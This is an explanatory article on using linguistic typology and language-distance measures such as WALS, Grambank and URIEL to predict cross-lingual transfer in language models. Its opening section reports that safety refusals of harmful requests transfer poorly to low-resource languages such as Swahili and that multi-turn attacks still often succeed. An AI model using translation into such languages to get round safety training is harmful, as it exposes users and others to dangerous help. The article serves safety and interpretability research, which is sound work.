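# Using Linguistic Typology to Predict Which Learned Behaviors Transfer Between Languages Inside Language Models

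## Background: languages, models and what it means to transfer

Linguistic typology is the study of how the world's languages differ and agree in structure. Linguists developed it to understand human language, but researchers now also use it to predict when something a language model learned in one language will carry over to another. This matters for safeguards, because a model trained mostly on English examples to refuse harmful requests might not refuse the same requests in Swahili.

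Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, ran a similar test. They gave three open-weight models from 2024 a set of 572 harmful English requests, along with machine translations into 22 other languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused in three of those languages.

| Model | English | Japanese | Swahili |
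|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 89.5 | 80.8 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 92.7 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 97.9 | 89.7 | 86.2 |

Qwen also refused 9% of harmless Swahili requests, so its refusal rate in Swahili was only about 14 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Gemma lost far less from English to Swahili. The distance between the two languages is the same for both models, so the difference between Qwen and Gemma must come from the models and their training.

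A model's compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model often gives dangerous help, since a model with weak Swahili may give garbled or useless answers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B on 75 other harmful prompts, in which an automatic classifier labeled 10.7% of the Swahili answers unsafe and none of the English ones. That gap is much smaller than the refusal figures suggest, although the prompts differ and the classifier may misread Swahili. The gap on single translated requests has largely closed in newer commercial models, according to a replication cited in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), but attacks spread over several turns of conversation still often succeed.

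### How one model handles many languages

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers compile the list from training text, so strings that are common there get their own token and rarer ones are split. On sentences with the same meaning, Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted 1.22 tokens per word in English and 1.87 in Swahili with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of the excess comes from Swahili grammar. The single word *ninakupenda* means "I love you": *ni-* is "I", *-na-* marks the present, *-ku-* is "you" and *-penda* is "love". *The Token Tax* (2025) notes that tokenizers often split such verbs into several tokens, and the splits need not fall where the meaningful parts join.

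Languages also have very unequal shares of the text that models learn from. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026 and 6.0% were in Spanish, the next most common language. Websites are only a stand-in for training text, but the organization that runs Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, has also said that its data "has always been biased towards English content" (Common Crawl, 2024). Swahili makes up less than 0.1% of that archive. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trained models further on African languages, found about 2.9 billion Swahili tokens across three open collections, and capped English at one billion tokens so that it would not outweigh the other languages. Researchers call the amount of text and tools available for a language its resource level. Since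 most developers do not publish their training mixtures, researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl to measure it.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers, a few dozen in models of the size above. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the current position, and feed-forward networks, which process the information at each position separately. In "The men near the cabinet…", for example, an attention head can carry the information that *men* is plural past *cabinet* to the point where the model must choose between *is* and *are*. After the last layer, the model assigns a score to every token that could come next.

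An ordinary model of this kind processes English and Swahili with the same layers and heads, so any specialization by language has to emerge in training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a rough pattern in which the early layers perform computations specific to the input language and the middle layers perform computations that several languages share.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it to predict text in every language they collected, then fine-tune it, which means training it for a shorter time on examples of the behavior they want. Safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, is part of the second stage. To study transfer, researchers fine-tune a model in one language, the source language, and test it in another, the target language. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger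 and Garrette, 2019) and *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) showed that a Google model trained on many languages could learn a task from examples in one of them and perform it in others. This surprised researchers because the model had never seen parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations.

### Typology, and what it is easy to confuse with it

Typologists compare how different languages perform the same function. *Modeling Language Variation and Universals* (Ponti, O'Horan and colleagues, 2018) defines a typological feature as an attribute, such as the order of subject, verb and object, paired with the value most widespread in a given language. Databases record these features for many languages, and researchers use them to calculate typological distance, a measure of how much two languages differ.

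Word order is the most familiar difference between languages. English puts the verb between the subject and the object ("Anna reads books"), while Japanese puts it at the end ("Anna books reads"). The order of adjectives and nouns also varies. In English the adjective comes first, as in *small child*, while in Swahili it follows the noun, as in *mtoto mdogo* (literally "child small").

Overt agreement is a visible change in the verb's form that depends on the subject's person or number. Italian verbs change throughout (*parlo*, *parli*, *parla* for "I speak", "you speak", "she speaks"), while Chinese verbs never change this way. English keeps only a remnant, the *-s* of *she speaks*, so *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an intermediate case.

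Number marking concerns the noun. English separates *man* from *men* and Italian *uomo* from *uomini*, whereas Chinese *shū* can mean one book or several. Number marking on nouns and agreement on verbs often go together, but they are separate features. A Chinese sentence about three books has no plural noun form and no verb that agrees with it, so an experiment on number agreement cannot include Chinese. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*.

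| Language | Basic order | Does the verb change with the subject? | Does the noun mark the plural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | subject–verb–object | mainly in the third person singular | yes (*book*, *books*) |
| Italian | subject–verb–object | yes (*parlo*, *parli*, *parla*) | yes (*libro*, *libri*) |
| Swahili | subject–verb–object | yes, by a prefix (*ninasoma*, *unasoma*, "I read", "you read") | yes, by a prefix (*mtoto*, *watoto*, "child", "children") |
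| Chinese | subject–verb–object | no | mostly no |
| Japanese | subject–object–verb | no | mostly no |

Typological similarity is distinct from both common ancestry and geographic closeness. English and Hindi are both Indo-European, yet Hindi puts its verb last, like Japanese and Turkish, to which it is unrelated. Neighboring languages can borrow grammar from one another. Albanian, Bulgarian and Romanian belong to different branches of Indo-European, but all attach the definite article to the end of the noun, which Ponti and colleagues attribute to the languages' long proximity in the Balkans. Other neighbors, such as Basque and Spanish, have kept very different grammars.

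A language's script is separate from its grammar. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar but different scripts. When Pires and colleagues fine-tuned their model to label parts of speech in Urdu, it labeled 91% of Hindi words correctly, though it had seen no labeled words in the Hindi script. The same kind of training in English gave 49% accuracy in Japanese, which differs from English in both script and word order. English and Swahili share an alphabet, but this did little to help Qwen's refusals transfer.

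In practice these kinds of closeness overlap, so they are hard to separate. Spanish and Italian are close in every respect, so good transfer between them doesn't show which kind of closeness explains it. Pairs that are close in one respect and distant in another are more useful. Family alone seems to be a poor guide. When Boguraev and colleagues grouped languages by how grammatical mechanisms carried over between them, the groups matched the language families only loosely.

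### Three claims that come apart

Writing about transfer often conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a behavior transfers, meaning that what the model learned from training in the source language also appears in the target language. Researchers can check this from outputs alone. The second is that the languages share the mechanism behind the behavior, meaning that the same internal components or directions produce it in both. Checking this requires looking inside the model. The third is that researchers can use the grammatical differences between two languages to predict how far the behavior or mechanism will transfer between them, before anyone has tested that pair.

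The distinction matters in practice because, as Gidi and colleagues point out, a finding or repair worked out in one language may hold in others that share the same mechanism. If the languages have separate mechanisms, researchers may have to work out the repair again in each, even when the model performed equally well in tests of all of them.

A behavior can transfer between languages without a shared mechanism. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, studied facts that multilingual BERT, a 2019 model, could supply correctly in several languages, such as the missing word in "William Pitt the Younger used to work in…". They compared which neurons were unusually active for that fact in each language. English and German had similar patterns, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the patterns of the two pairs differed. The answers alone would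 not have revealed this. If the difference reflects how the model recalls the fact, editing the neurons behind the English answer could leave the Malay answer unchanged.

Mechanisms can also be similar without being shared. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines sentences in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives something away, and the model must name the recipient. A model trained on English and another trained on Chinese solved this in much the same way: some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. The two models have no components in common and arrived at their solutions independently. There is no obvious reason why two parts of a single multilingual model could not do the same.

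Sharing can also be partial. In the same study, a multilingual model had to turn a present-tense verb into the past tense, which requires an ending in English but no change in Chinese. The attention heads that copied the verb were active in both languages, and the model used its feed-forward networks to add the ending only in English. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports language-specific signals even inside components that several languages use.

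A model may also use different mechanisms in two languages for reasons unrelated to language. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that variants of what looks like a single task can rely on different mechanisms in the same model. It would therefore help to measure how much the mechanisms differ between two English wordings of the same request before concluding that a model has a separate mechanism for Swahili.

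In the Swahili example, information inside the model transfers but the refusal behavior does not. Aziz and colleagues used ten languages with plenty of text to find the direction in the models' activations along which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. They then scored requests in other languages by their position along that direction. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far above chance. So information about harm is present in a form that languages share, even when the model goes on to answer, but the mechanism that turns it into a refusal works less reliably.

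The claim that typology predicts transfer is separate from the other two claims. If a behavior carried over perfectly to every language through one shared mechanism, typology would predict nothing, because there would be no differences to predict. Conversely, typological distance might predict transfer quite well even if the amount of text alone determined it, because many of the languages closest to English in grammar also have a great deal of text on the web. Typological predictions can also be wrong. On the three features in the table above, Swahili is closer to English than Japanese is, yet all three models refused more often in Japanese, as resource level would predict. Three features are far too few to settle anything, however.

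Researchers test whether languages share a mechanism inside a model with probes and with causal interventions, which give stronger evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers might train one on activations from many English sentences to tell singular subjects from plural ones, then try it on Italian. If it still works, the model encodes number in a similar way in both languages. But the model may not use that information, and a flexible enough probe can learn the distinction by itself, which is why, as Boguraev and colleagues recount, the field moved toward causal interventions. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, they save an activation from "The men near the cabinet" and insert it while the model processes "The man near the cabinet". If the model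 now prefers *are* to *is*, the activation carries number in a form that affects the output. To test for sharing, they find the relevant part of the activations in English and swap that same part in Italian, to see whether the model's preference changes from *è* to *sono*. A swap can also change the output by disturbing more than researchers intended, so Boguraev and colleagues repeated theirs with unrelated words in place of the verbs, where it should have no effect.

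By this standard, the comparison of neurons for the fact about Pitt and the harmfulness scores for Swahili are both readings of activations. A score can separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly even if the model's refusals depend on something else. To test whether refusals depend on what the score measures, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model still refuses.

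## From grammar descriptions to distances between languages

The comparison of English with Swahili and Japanese above used only three features of grammar. To compare hundreds of languages on hundreds of features, researchers need one number for each pair of languages, and they get it in four steps. A linguist writes a grammar of each language, and database compilers code that grammar as answers to fixed questions. A program then turns the answers into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and a formula calculates the distance between two vectors. The choices people make in these steps can change the distance a great deal, even though the languages themselves stay the same.

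### From a grammar to a coded feature

Many languages have no detailed written grammar. Hammarstrom (2015), in *Basic Word Order Typology*, sorted 7,529 languages by the fullest description available for each. About a third had a full grammar and a quarter had a shorter sketch, but for more than a fifth the best source was a word list. Word order is relatively easy to extract from such material, and Hammarstrom still found data on it for 5,230 languages.

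The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) has more than a hundred chapters, each of which codes one feature for a sample of languages. Many chapters place each language in exactly one category (Ivani and Bickel, 2023, *Databases for comparative syntactic research*). Dryer's chapter on basic word order, *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, classifies 1,376 languages: 564 as subject–object–verb (SOV), 488 as subject–verb–object (SVO), 135 as having one of the four other orders, and 189 as having no dominant order.

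In WALS, a word order is dominant if it is the only one possible or the one speakers use most. Where text counts exist, Dryer's *Determining Dominant Word Order* requires the dominant order to be more than twice as common as the next. Where they don't, the coding depends on the grammar's wording, which can be misleading. One grammar of Macushi, a language of Brazil, describes object–verb–subject as the basic order, but subject–object–verb is about equally common in its author's counts. Dryer relied on the counts and listed Macushi as having no dominant order.

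A single category hides much of how a language orders its words. WALS lists Russian as SVO, like English, although Russian word order is flexible. It lists German as having no dominant order because the main verb moves: *Der Lehrer trinkt das Wasser* ("the teacher drinks the water") is SVO, while *Der Lehrer hat das Wasser getrunken* ("the teacher has drunk the water") puts the main verb last. German is therefore in the same category as Nunggubuyu, an Australian language in which most or all of the six possible orders of subject, verb and object are common.

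Grambank, a newer database, records which orders are possible instead of which one dominates. Grambank's *Feature GB131* covers verb-initial order, Grambank's *Feature GB132* verb-medial order and Grambank's *Feature GB133* verb-final order, and a language can get a yes on more than one. Nez Perce, a language of North America, allows all six orders of subject, object and verb, so it gets a yes for verb-final order although it is nothing like Japanese. "Possible" has a limit here, since the coders count only neutral sentences and ignore orders that speakers use for emphasis or contrast. That line is hard to draw. Grambank's own page gives Mangarrayi, an Australian language, a yes on the strength of verb-final sentences that the page describes as pragmatically marked, which under the coding rules should not count. (The word may be a slip for "unmarked".)

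Both databases classify clauses with a full noun as both subject and object, which Dryer notes are not especially frequent in speech because at least one of the two is usually a pronoun. Levshina (2025) examined 150 treebanks, collections of text with the grammatical relations marked, and found few verb-final clauses with both a subject and an object expressed, even in mainly verb-final languages. A language model learns from text, so the label "SOV" may describe less of its training data than one might expect. The feature is still informative because the order of verb and object correlates with many other features, such as whether a language has prepositions or postpositions.

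### From features to a vector

*URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) describes a resource that combines WALS with several other sources. URIEL is the data, and lang2vec is the tool that returns vectors for a list of language codes. Nearly all the typological values are 0 or 1, so a WALS feature with several categories becomes several yes-or-no features.

| | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Prepositions | Postpositions |
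|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malagasy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

English and Malagasy differ in one respect, the position of the subject, but their vectors differ in two places. When features depend on one another like this, some differences get extra weight. Ivani and Bickel warn that databases like WALS do not mark such dependencies, so an analysis across many features can easily miss them.

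URIEL also has vectors for ancestry and location. These draw on Glottolog, a catalog that gives each language a code, a place in a family tree and geographic coordinates. Keeping these vectors separate from the typological ones lets researchers compare grammar, ancestry and geography as predictors.

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) extended URIEL with five more databases, including Grambank. Of URIEL's 289 typological features, 103 concerned syntax and the rest described sounds, whereas 607 of the 800 features in URIEL+ concern syntax or word forms. The overall "typological distance" therefore measures something different in each resource, and anyone studying grammar in a text model would do better to use the syntactic distance alone. Neither resource records a language's script.

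The table summarizes the five resources. The figures for WALS come from Ivani and Bickel, those for Grambank and Glottolog from *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023), and those for URIEL and URIEL+ from Khan and colleagues.

| Resource | What it records | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| WALS | Usually one category per language for each feature | Over 2,600, but a few hundred in most chapters |
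| Grambank | Answers to 195 questions about grammar, mostly yes or no | 2,430 |
| Glottolog | Family tree, location and a code for each language | About 7,000 |
| URIEL with lang2vec | Vectors for syntax, sounds, ancestry and location | Vectors for 7,970, distances for 4,005 |
| URIEL+ | URIEL plus five databases | Some data for 8,071, typological distances for 4,366 |

### From two vectors to a distance

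Hamming distance is the share of features on which two languages differ:

Hamming distance = (number of positions where u and v differ) / (number of positions)

Cosine distance treats the vectors as arrows and depends on the angle between them:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For vectors of 0s and 1s, u · v is the number of features both languages have, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the number of features the first language has.

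Suppose language A has the feature vector (1,0,1,1,0) and language B has (1,1,1,0,0). They differ on the second and fourth features, so the Hamming distance is 2/5 = 0.4. Each language has three features, two of which they share, so the cosine distance is 1 − 2/(√3 × √3) ≈ 0.33.

When two languages both lack a feature, as A and B lack the fifth, Hamming distance counts this as agreement and cosine distance ignores it. Cosine distance therefore depends on how the compilers phrased their questions. If they had asked whether a language *lacks* the fifth feature, both answers would change from 0 to 1 and the cosine distance would fall from 0.33 to 0.25. The Hamming distance would stay at 0.4.

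Now suppose nobody has recorded B's third feature, and a program fills the gap with 0. B becomes (1,1,0,0,0), which shares only one feature with A. The cosine distance rises to 1 − 1/(√3 × √2) = 0.59, and the Hamming distance to 0.6. Leaving the third feature out of the comparison would give 0.5 on both measures, although B itself has not changed.

Researchers using URIEL could not easily tell how its distances were calculated, because the lang2vec documentation gave the cosine formula while URIEL's own gave angular distance, a related measure that uses the angle itself. In *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the published distances with each formula and with different ways of merging sources. Cosine distance matched only about 24% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places. Angular distance, doubled to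 run from 0 to 1, matched about 93% when combined with a "union" rule, which counts a feature as present if any source lists it. None of the methods they tried reproduced the rest. On the doubled angular measure, A and B are 0.54 apart with complete data and 0.73 apart with the gap filled by 0.

### What happens when the data are missing

Typological databases usually have gaps. Skirgård and colleagues report that WALS lacks 84% of its possible values. Toossi and colleagues found that 1,251 (31%) of the 4,005 languages for which URIEL gave distances had no typological data, and 43% had no data on syntax. Languages with some syntactic data most commonly had 11 to 15 recorded features.

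URIEL gave distances for all of these languages anyway. The method that best reproduced those distances replaces each missing value with 0 if the language has some data, and the whole vector with 1s if it has none. Any two languages without data then have a distance of zero, and the distance between a language with data and one without depends only on how many features the first one has. In the example above, a language with no data would have a cosine distance of 0.23 from A, making it closer to A than B is, even though B shares two features with A.

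Filling missing values with 0s has a less visible effect on partly described languages. Suppose one language has 40 features marked as present and another has only 10, because linguists have recorded little else about it. Even if all 10 are among the first language's 40, the cosine distance is 1 − 10/√(40 × 10) = 0.5. Poorly described languages therefore tend to appear far from well-described ones such as English. Most of them also have little text, so a raw URIEL distance from English partly measures how much linguists have recorded about a language and how much text exists in it.

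Some of the published distances are strange. In URIEL, the syntactic distance between Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly the same language, is 0.71, compared with 0.46 for English and French. In URIEL+, the distance between Croatian and Serbian is 0. Cuna and Boruca, two indigenous languages of Central America, have an overall distance of exactly 0 in URIEL, which is what two empty vectors would produce, and 0.51 in URIEL+.

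URIEL+ estimates missing values from known ones, which is called imputation, only if the user chooses a method for it. Otherwise, it returns no distance between two languages that have no recorded features in common. It also provides confidence scores based on how complete the data are, how well the sources agree and how well the imputation method performed in tests. Adding databases helped less with the gaps than one might expect, because each database brought new features that are not recorded for most languages. In the combined table, 87% of values are still missing.

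Littell and colleagues had already offered imputed vectors, which fill each gap with a weighted vote among the ten languages nearest in ancestry, location and known features. For example, their sources had no syntactic data for Slovak, but its syntax is probably much like that of Czech. They reported 93% accuracy but did not publish the details needed to repeat the calculation. URIEL+ includes a nearest-neighbor method, a neural network method called MIDASpy, and SoftImpute, which assumes that a few underlying patterns account for most of the table.

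Khan and colleagues tested the three methods by hiding 20% of the known values and trying to recover them. SoftImpute did best, with 89% accuracy, but that is only nine points more than using each feature's average. It also missed 27% of the features that were present. Real gaps are probably harder to fill, because they cluster in languages that linguists have barely described, while the hidden values usually belong to languages with other data to go on.

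Imputing a language's missing features from its relatives also makes typology harder to separate from ancestry. The method works because related languages tend to have similar grammars. Skirgård and colleagues estimated how strongly each Grambank feature follows the family tree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.72, and verb-final order had the highest value, 0.98, so a guess based on relatives will often be right about word order. But when most of a language's features are imputed this way, its typological distances to other languages largely reflect the family tree. A study that uses such distances can't show that grammar predicts transfer better than ancestry does.

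### Disagreements, proportions and shorter feature lists

Even recorded values depend on the database. *The Past, Present, and Future of Typological Databases in NLP* (Baylor, Ploeger and Bjerva, 2023) compares WALS with Grambank on features that both cover. On the order of subject, object and verb, the two matched exactly for 58% of languages on average. Agreement rose to 98% when the dominant order in WALS only had to be among the possible orders in Grambank, so most of this disagreement comes from the databases recording different things. Agreement on the order of noun and adjective was only 80%, which is harder to explain away.

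Baylor and colleagues attribute the mismatches to plain errors, to sources that describe different varieties of a language, and to the use of categories for things that vary by degree. French is an example of the last two. Most French adjectives follow the noun, but some common ones precede it, as in *mon cher ami* ("my dear friend"). The noun came first 72% of the time in one treebank that includes medical text, but only 34% of the time in one spoken treebank. A database with a single entry for French cannot record this variation.

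A gradient measure records how often a language uses each word order instead of assigning the language to a category. *Multilingual Gradient Word-Order Typology from Universal Dependencies* (Baylor, Ploeger and Bjerva, 2024) reports these proportions for five features, including the order of object and verb, using 132 treebanks covering 91 languages. Such a measure distinguishes a language that puts the noun before the adjective 90% of the time from one that does so 60% of the time, even if a database lists both as "noun–adjective" or both as "variable".

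Researchers can also use entropy to measure how much the order varies. If one of two orders occurs with proportion p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 0 when speakers always use the same order, 1 when they use both equally, and about 0.47 for a 90–10 split. Entropy doesn't show which order is more common, so it complements the proportion. *Token-based typology and word order entropy* reports that the order of subject and object varies only slightly more in written Japanese than in English, although linguists have often classed Japanese as having much freer word order.

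These measures probably match what a language model learns more closely, since they describe text rather than a linguist's summary of it. Their main weakness is coverage, because they need annotated text, which few languages have. The type of text also affects the result. In one English treebank, nouns came before their adjectives 31% of the time, compared with 1% or 2% in the others. Many of these cases were dates in questions about flights, such as "April twelfth". For this reason, Baylor and colleagues recommend comparing languages on translations of the same texts.

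Another response to poor data is to use fewer features. *Less is More* (Ng, Hoang and Lee, 2025) reduced the 800 features of URIEL+ to sets of 100 to 700, then imputed the missing values. It compared the resulting distances, for 28 pairs of languages from Central and South America, with a measure that linguists had designed to account for dependencies between features. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.26 with all 800 features and 0.36 with the best set of 300, which favored features that vary little among otherwise similar languages.

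That is weak evidence for any particular list. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and 0.36 was the best result from four selection methods at several sizes, so some of the gain may be luck. The low baseline perhaps matters more. In a similar comparison on 20 pairs, Khan and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.19 for URIEL+ and −0.05 for URIEL, and the difference was also not significant. For these poorly documented languages, the standard distances had little detectable relation to a measure that linguists built more carefully. Ng and colleagues add that any single number oversimplifies, because two languages can be close in syntax and far apart in sounds.

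A single relevant feature may be more useful than any overall distance for studying one mechanism. For example, whether verbs agree with their subjects is clearly relevant to how a model handles agreement, while most of the other 799 features are not. Overall distances are more useful for broad tasks, such as ranking possible source languages before training.

### Distances taken from a translation model

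Some researchers take the distances from a trained model instead of from grammars and databases. *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction* (2017) describes an early example, a translation model trained on 1,017 languages that produced a vector for each one. These vectors helped predict features in URIEL, especially word order and case markers, so the model had learned about grammar from text alone. Predicting exact proportions is harder. When Baylor and colleagues used these vectors and another learned set to predict their gradient values, most of the predictions were worse than guessing the average, though they had only about 40 languages to train on.

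Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose a newer measure, called Attention Transport Distance, in *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*. They used M2M-100, a translation model from Meta, to translate the same English news sentences into many languages. As the model generates each token of a translation, its attention heads give more weight to some English tokens than to others. For each target language, Zhao and colleagues averaged these weights over the heads and combined them over the whole translation to get the share of attention that each English token received.

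They then compared the shares for two languages using the Wasserstein-2 distance. It is based on the least movement of attention between tokens needed to turn one distribution into the other, with longer moves counting more. The average over all sentences is the distance between the two languages. Because every language uses the same English tokens as its reference, the method can compare languages that have no tokens in common.

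Many of the distances between 81 languages that the model translates reliably make sense. Czech and Slovak are 0.91 apart. Urdu is closer to Hindi (1.27) than to Farsi (1.49), although it shares its script with Farsi. The measure also groups unrelated neighbors. Finnish and Estonian are closer to Lithuanian and Latvian than to Hungarian, their distant relative. Zhao and colleagues think this reflects shared vocabulary, which is not a typological feature.

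The evidence that the measure detects word order is mixed. Vietnamese, an SVO language, had an average distance of 1.41 to other SVO languages and 1.73 to the rest. However, Vietnamese is unusually close to well-resourced European languages in general, and many of those are SVO, so word order may not be the reason. Japanese was no closer to other SOV languages (1.87) than to languages with different orders (1.77). The method may be partly responsible, because combining the weights over the whole translation discards the information about which output word drew on which English word, and a difference in word order would show most directly there.

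Other results seem to reflect the model more than the languages. Tamil is at least 2.53 from every other language, and Amharic is 2.29 from Arabic, a related language. Tamil and Amharic are among the languages that M2M-100 translates worst, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model never learned stable representations for them. Zhao and colleagues have no firm explanation for why Belarusian is 1.90 from Russian, about twice the distance between Czech and Slovak.

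Tamil shows the risk of circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher finds that M2M-100 transfers skills poorly to Tamil and notes Tamil's large Attention Transport Distance from every other language. The distance would correctly predict the failure but not explain it, because both could result from the model having learned too little Tamil. Claims about shared mechanisms have the same problem. Similar attention patterns in two languages are already a sign that the model processes them alike, so a distance calculated from those patterns can't be independent evidence of why it does.

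Taking the distance from a different model only partly avoids circularity. Developers train most models on similar collections of web text, so a language that is scarce in one model's data is usually scarce in another's, and two languages may also look close because their tokens overlap. Circularity matters less if the aim is only to forecast. A distance calculated from a model's translations could help predict that its refusals will fail in some language, provided that nobody used the refusal results to calculate it. But testing whether grammar explains the failure requires features that linguists recorded without reference to the model, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside such outside knowledge.

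## Predicting task performance from language distance

Researchers most often use language distances to choose a source language. When a task has no training data in the target language, developers have to train the model on data in another language, and some languages work much better than others. They could train one model per candidate language, but that is expensive, and many candidates have no ready dataset. If distance predicts transfer, developers can pick the closest language and train once.

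### Choosing a source language as a ranking problem

In *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) treated the choice of source language as a ranking problem and built a system called LangRank to solve it. They first trained models on many pairs of languages for four tasks: translating into English, linking names to an English knowledge base, tagging parts of speech, and dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which others). For each target language, they ranked the sources by the resulting scores. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict that ranking from six URIEL distances and from properties of the datasets, such as their size and how many words they share. To test LangRank, they hid one language at a time, trained the trees on the rest, and ranked the possible sources for the hidden language.

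They scored each ranking with NDCG. The best source for a target has relevance 10, the next best 9, and so on down to 0. A source with relevance γ in position i contributes (2^γ − 1) / log₂(i + 1). NDCG is the total for the first three positions as a percentage of the highest possible total. Swapping the best two sources in a perfect ranking lowers the score from 100 to 87.

Using only the URIEL distances, LangRank scored higher on all four tasks than any single distance or dataset property. In parsing, it scored 59.6, compared with 52.3 for word overlap, the best single measure. Syntactic distance alone scored only 22.9 in parsing and 4.1 in tagging, while geographic distance scored 46.4 and 15.7.

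Geographic distance was a poor guide to which additional training languages would most improve translation from Bengali. Its top three were Burmese, Hindi and Marathi, which actually ranked 30th, 27th and 41st. The best were Hungarian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and LangRank correctly put Hungarian and Turkish at the top. Those two also helped with many unrelated target languages, which Lin and colleagues tentatively attribute in part to the size of the Hungarian and Turkish datasets.

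### The best distance depends on the task

Syntactic distance looks like a much better predictor in a larger comparison. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) covers 263 languages from 33 families. It tests taggers and parsers trained on 70 source languages in 153 target languages, and topic classifiers in 194 languages. It avoids the worst problems with missing data by leaving out unrecorded features and dropping any pair of languages with fewer than half of the features recorded for both.

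For each target language, they correlated the scores from different source languages with each measure of similarity, then averaged the correlations over the targets. Some target languages are easier than others whatever the source, and comparing sources for one target at a time removes that difference.

| Task | Strongest predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | Syntactic similarity | 0.57 |
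| Part-of-speech tagging | Syntactic similarity | 0.37 |
| Topic classification from counts of character sequences | Shared three-character sequences | 0.65 |
| Topic classification from multilingual BERT's activations | Shared characters | 0.27 |

Most of these results are intuitive. A parser relies on how a language arranges its words, while a classifier that counts character sequences can only use strings that appeared in its training data. The last row is closest to how developers use language models today, and no measure of similarity predicted transfer well there. Transfer depended on whether multilingual BERT's original training data included the languages. Average accuracy was 68% when the data included both source and target, 47% with only the target, 36% with only the source and 33% with neither.

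Blaschke and colleagues suggest that their results for syntax differ from those of Lin and colleagues because the two studies used different languages and training methods. Lin and colleagues, for instance, added training data in the target language where it existed.

A modest correlation can still be useful for choosing a source language. In parsing, the syntactically closest source scored on average 7 percentage points below the best one. The closest relative in the family tree did almost as well, at 8 points below, so this result is weak evidence on whether grammar matters separately from ancestry. Training on the three syntactically closest languages and keeping the best result cut the gap to 3 points. Choosing the source that had worked best for tagging cut it to 1 point. The same models performed both tasks, which must have helped, but measured transfer on a similar task seems to be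 a better guide than any distance.

### Ten tasks and four ways to choose

*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of selection methods. It covers ten datasets, each counted as a task.

| Task | Dataset | Source languages | Target languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | SIB-200 | 176 | 185 |
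| Topic classification | Taxi1500 | 32 | 762 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | XNLI | 15 | 15 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Universal Dependencies | 73 | 147 |
| Dependency parsing | Universal Dependencies | 73 | 147 |
| Finding names in text | WikiANN | 55 | 144 |
| Finding names in text | MasakhaNER | 19 | 19 |
| Answering questions about a passage | TyDiQA | 9 | 9 |
| Answering questions about a passage | XQuAD | 12 | 12 |
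| Translation | OPUS-100 | 38 | 87 |

Ng and colleagues used two models, XLM-R (270 million parameters) and mT5 (580 million). XLM-R is an encoder, which turns text into activations that a small added component uses to predict a label. mT5 combines an encoder with a decoder that generates text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each source language separately and tested it on every target language, without any training in the target language. They did not use XLM-R for translation or mT5 for parsing, which leaves 18 combinations of task and model.

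They compared four ways of choosing the source:

- **A single distance.** The source is the language closest to the target on one of six measures: typology, ancestry, geography, script, the sound of basic vocabulary, or the size of the two Wikipedias.
- **An average of all six distances**, an approach from *Modality Matching Matters* (2025). One version averages the distances themselves. Another averages ranks instead: each distance gives a language 1/(60 + its rank), and the language with the highest total wins.
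- **A trained ranker.** This works like LangRank and learns from transfer scores on the same task in other target languages. One version, LightGBM, uses decision trees, and another uses a small neural network.
- **A ranker built on model representations**, which compares a model's activations for different languages and uses no linguistic database.

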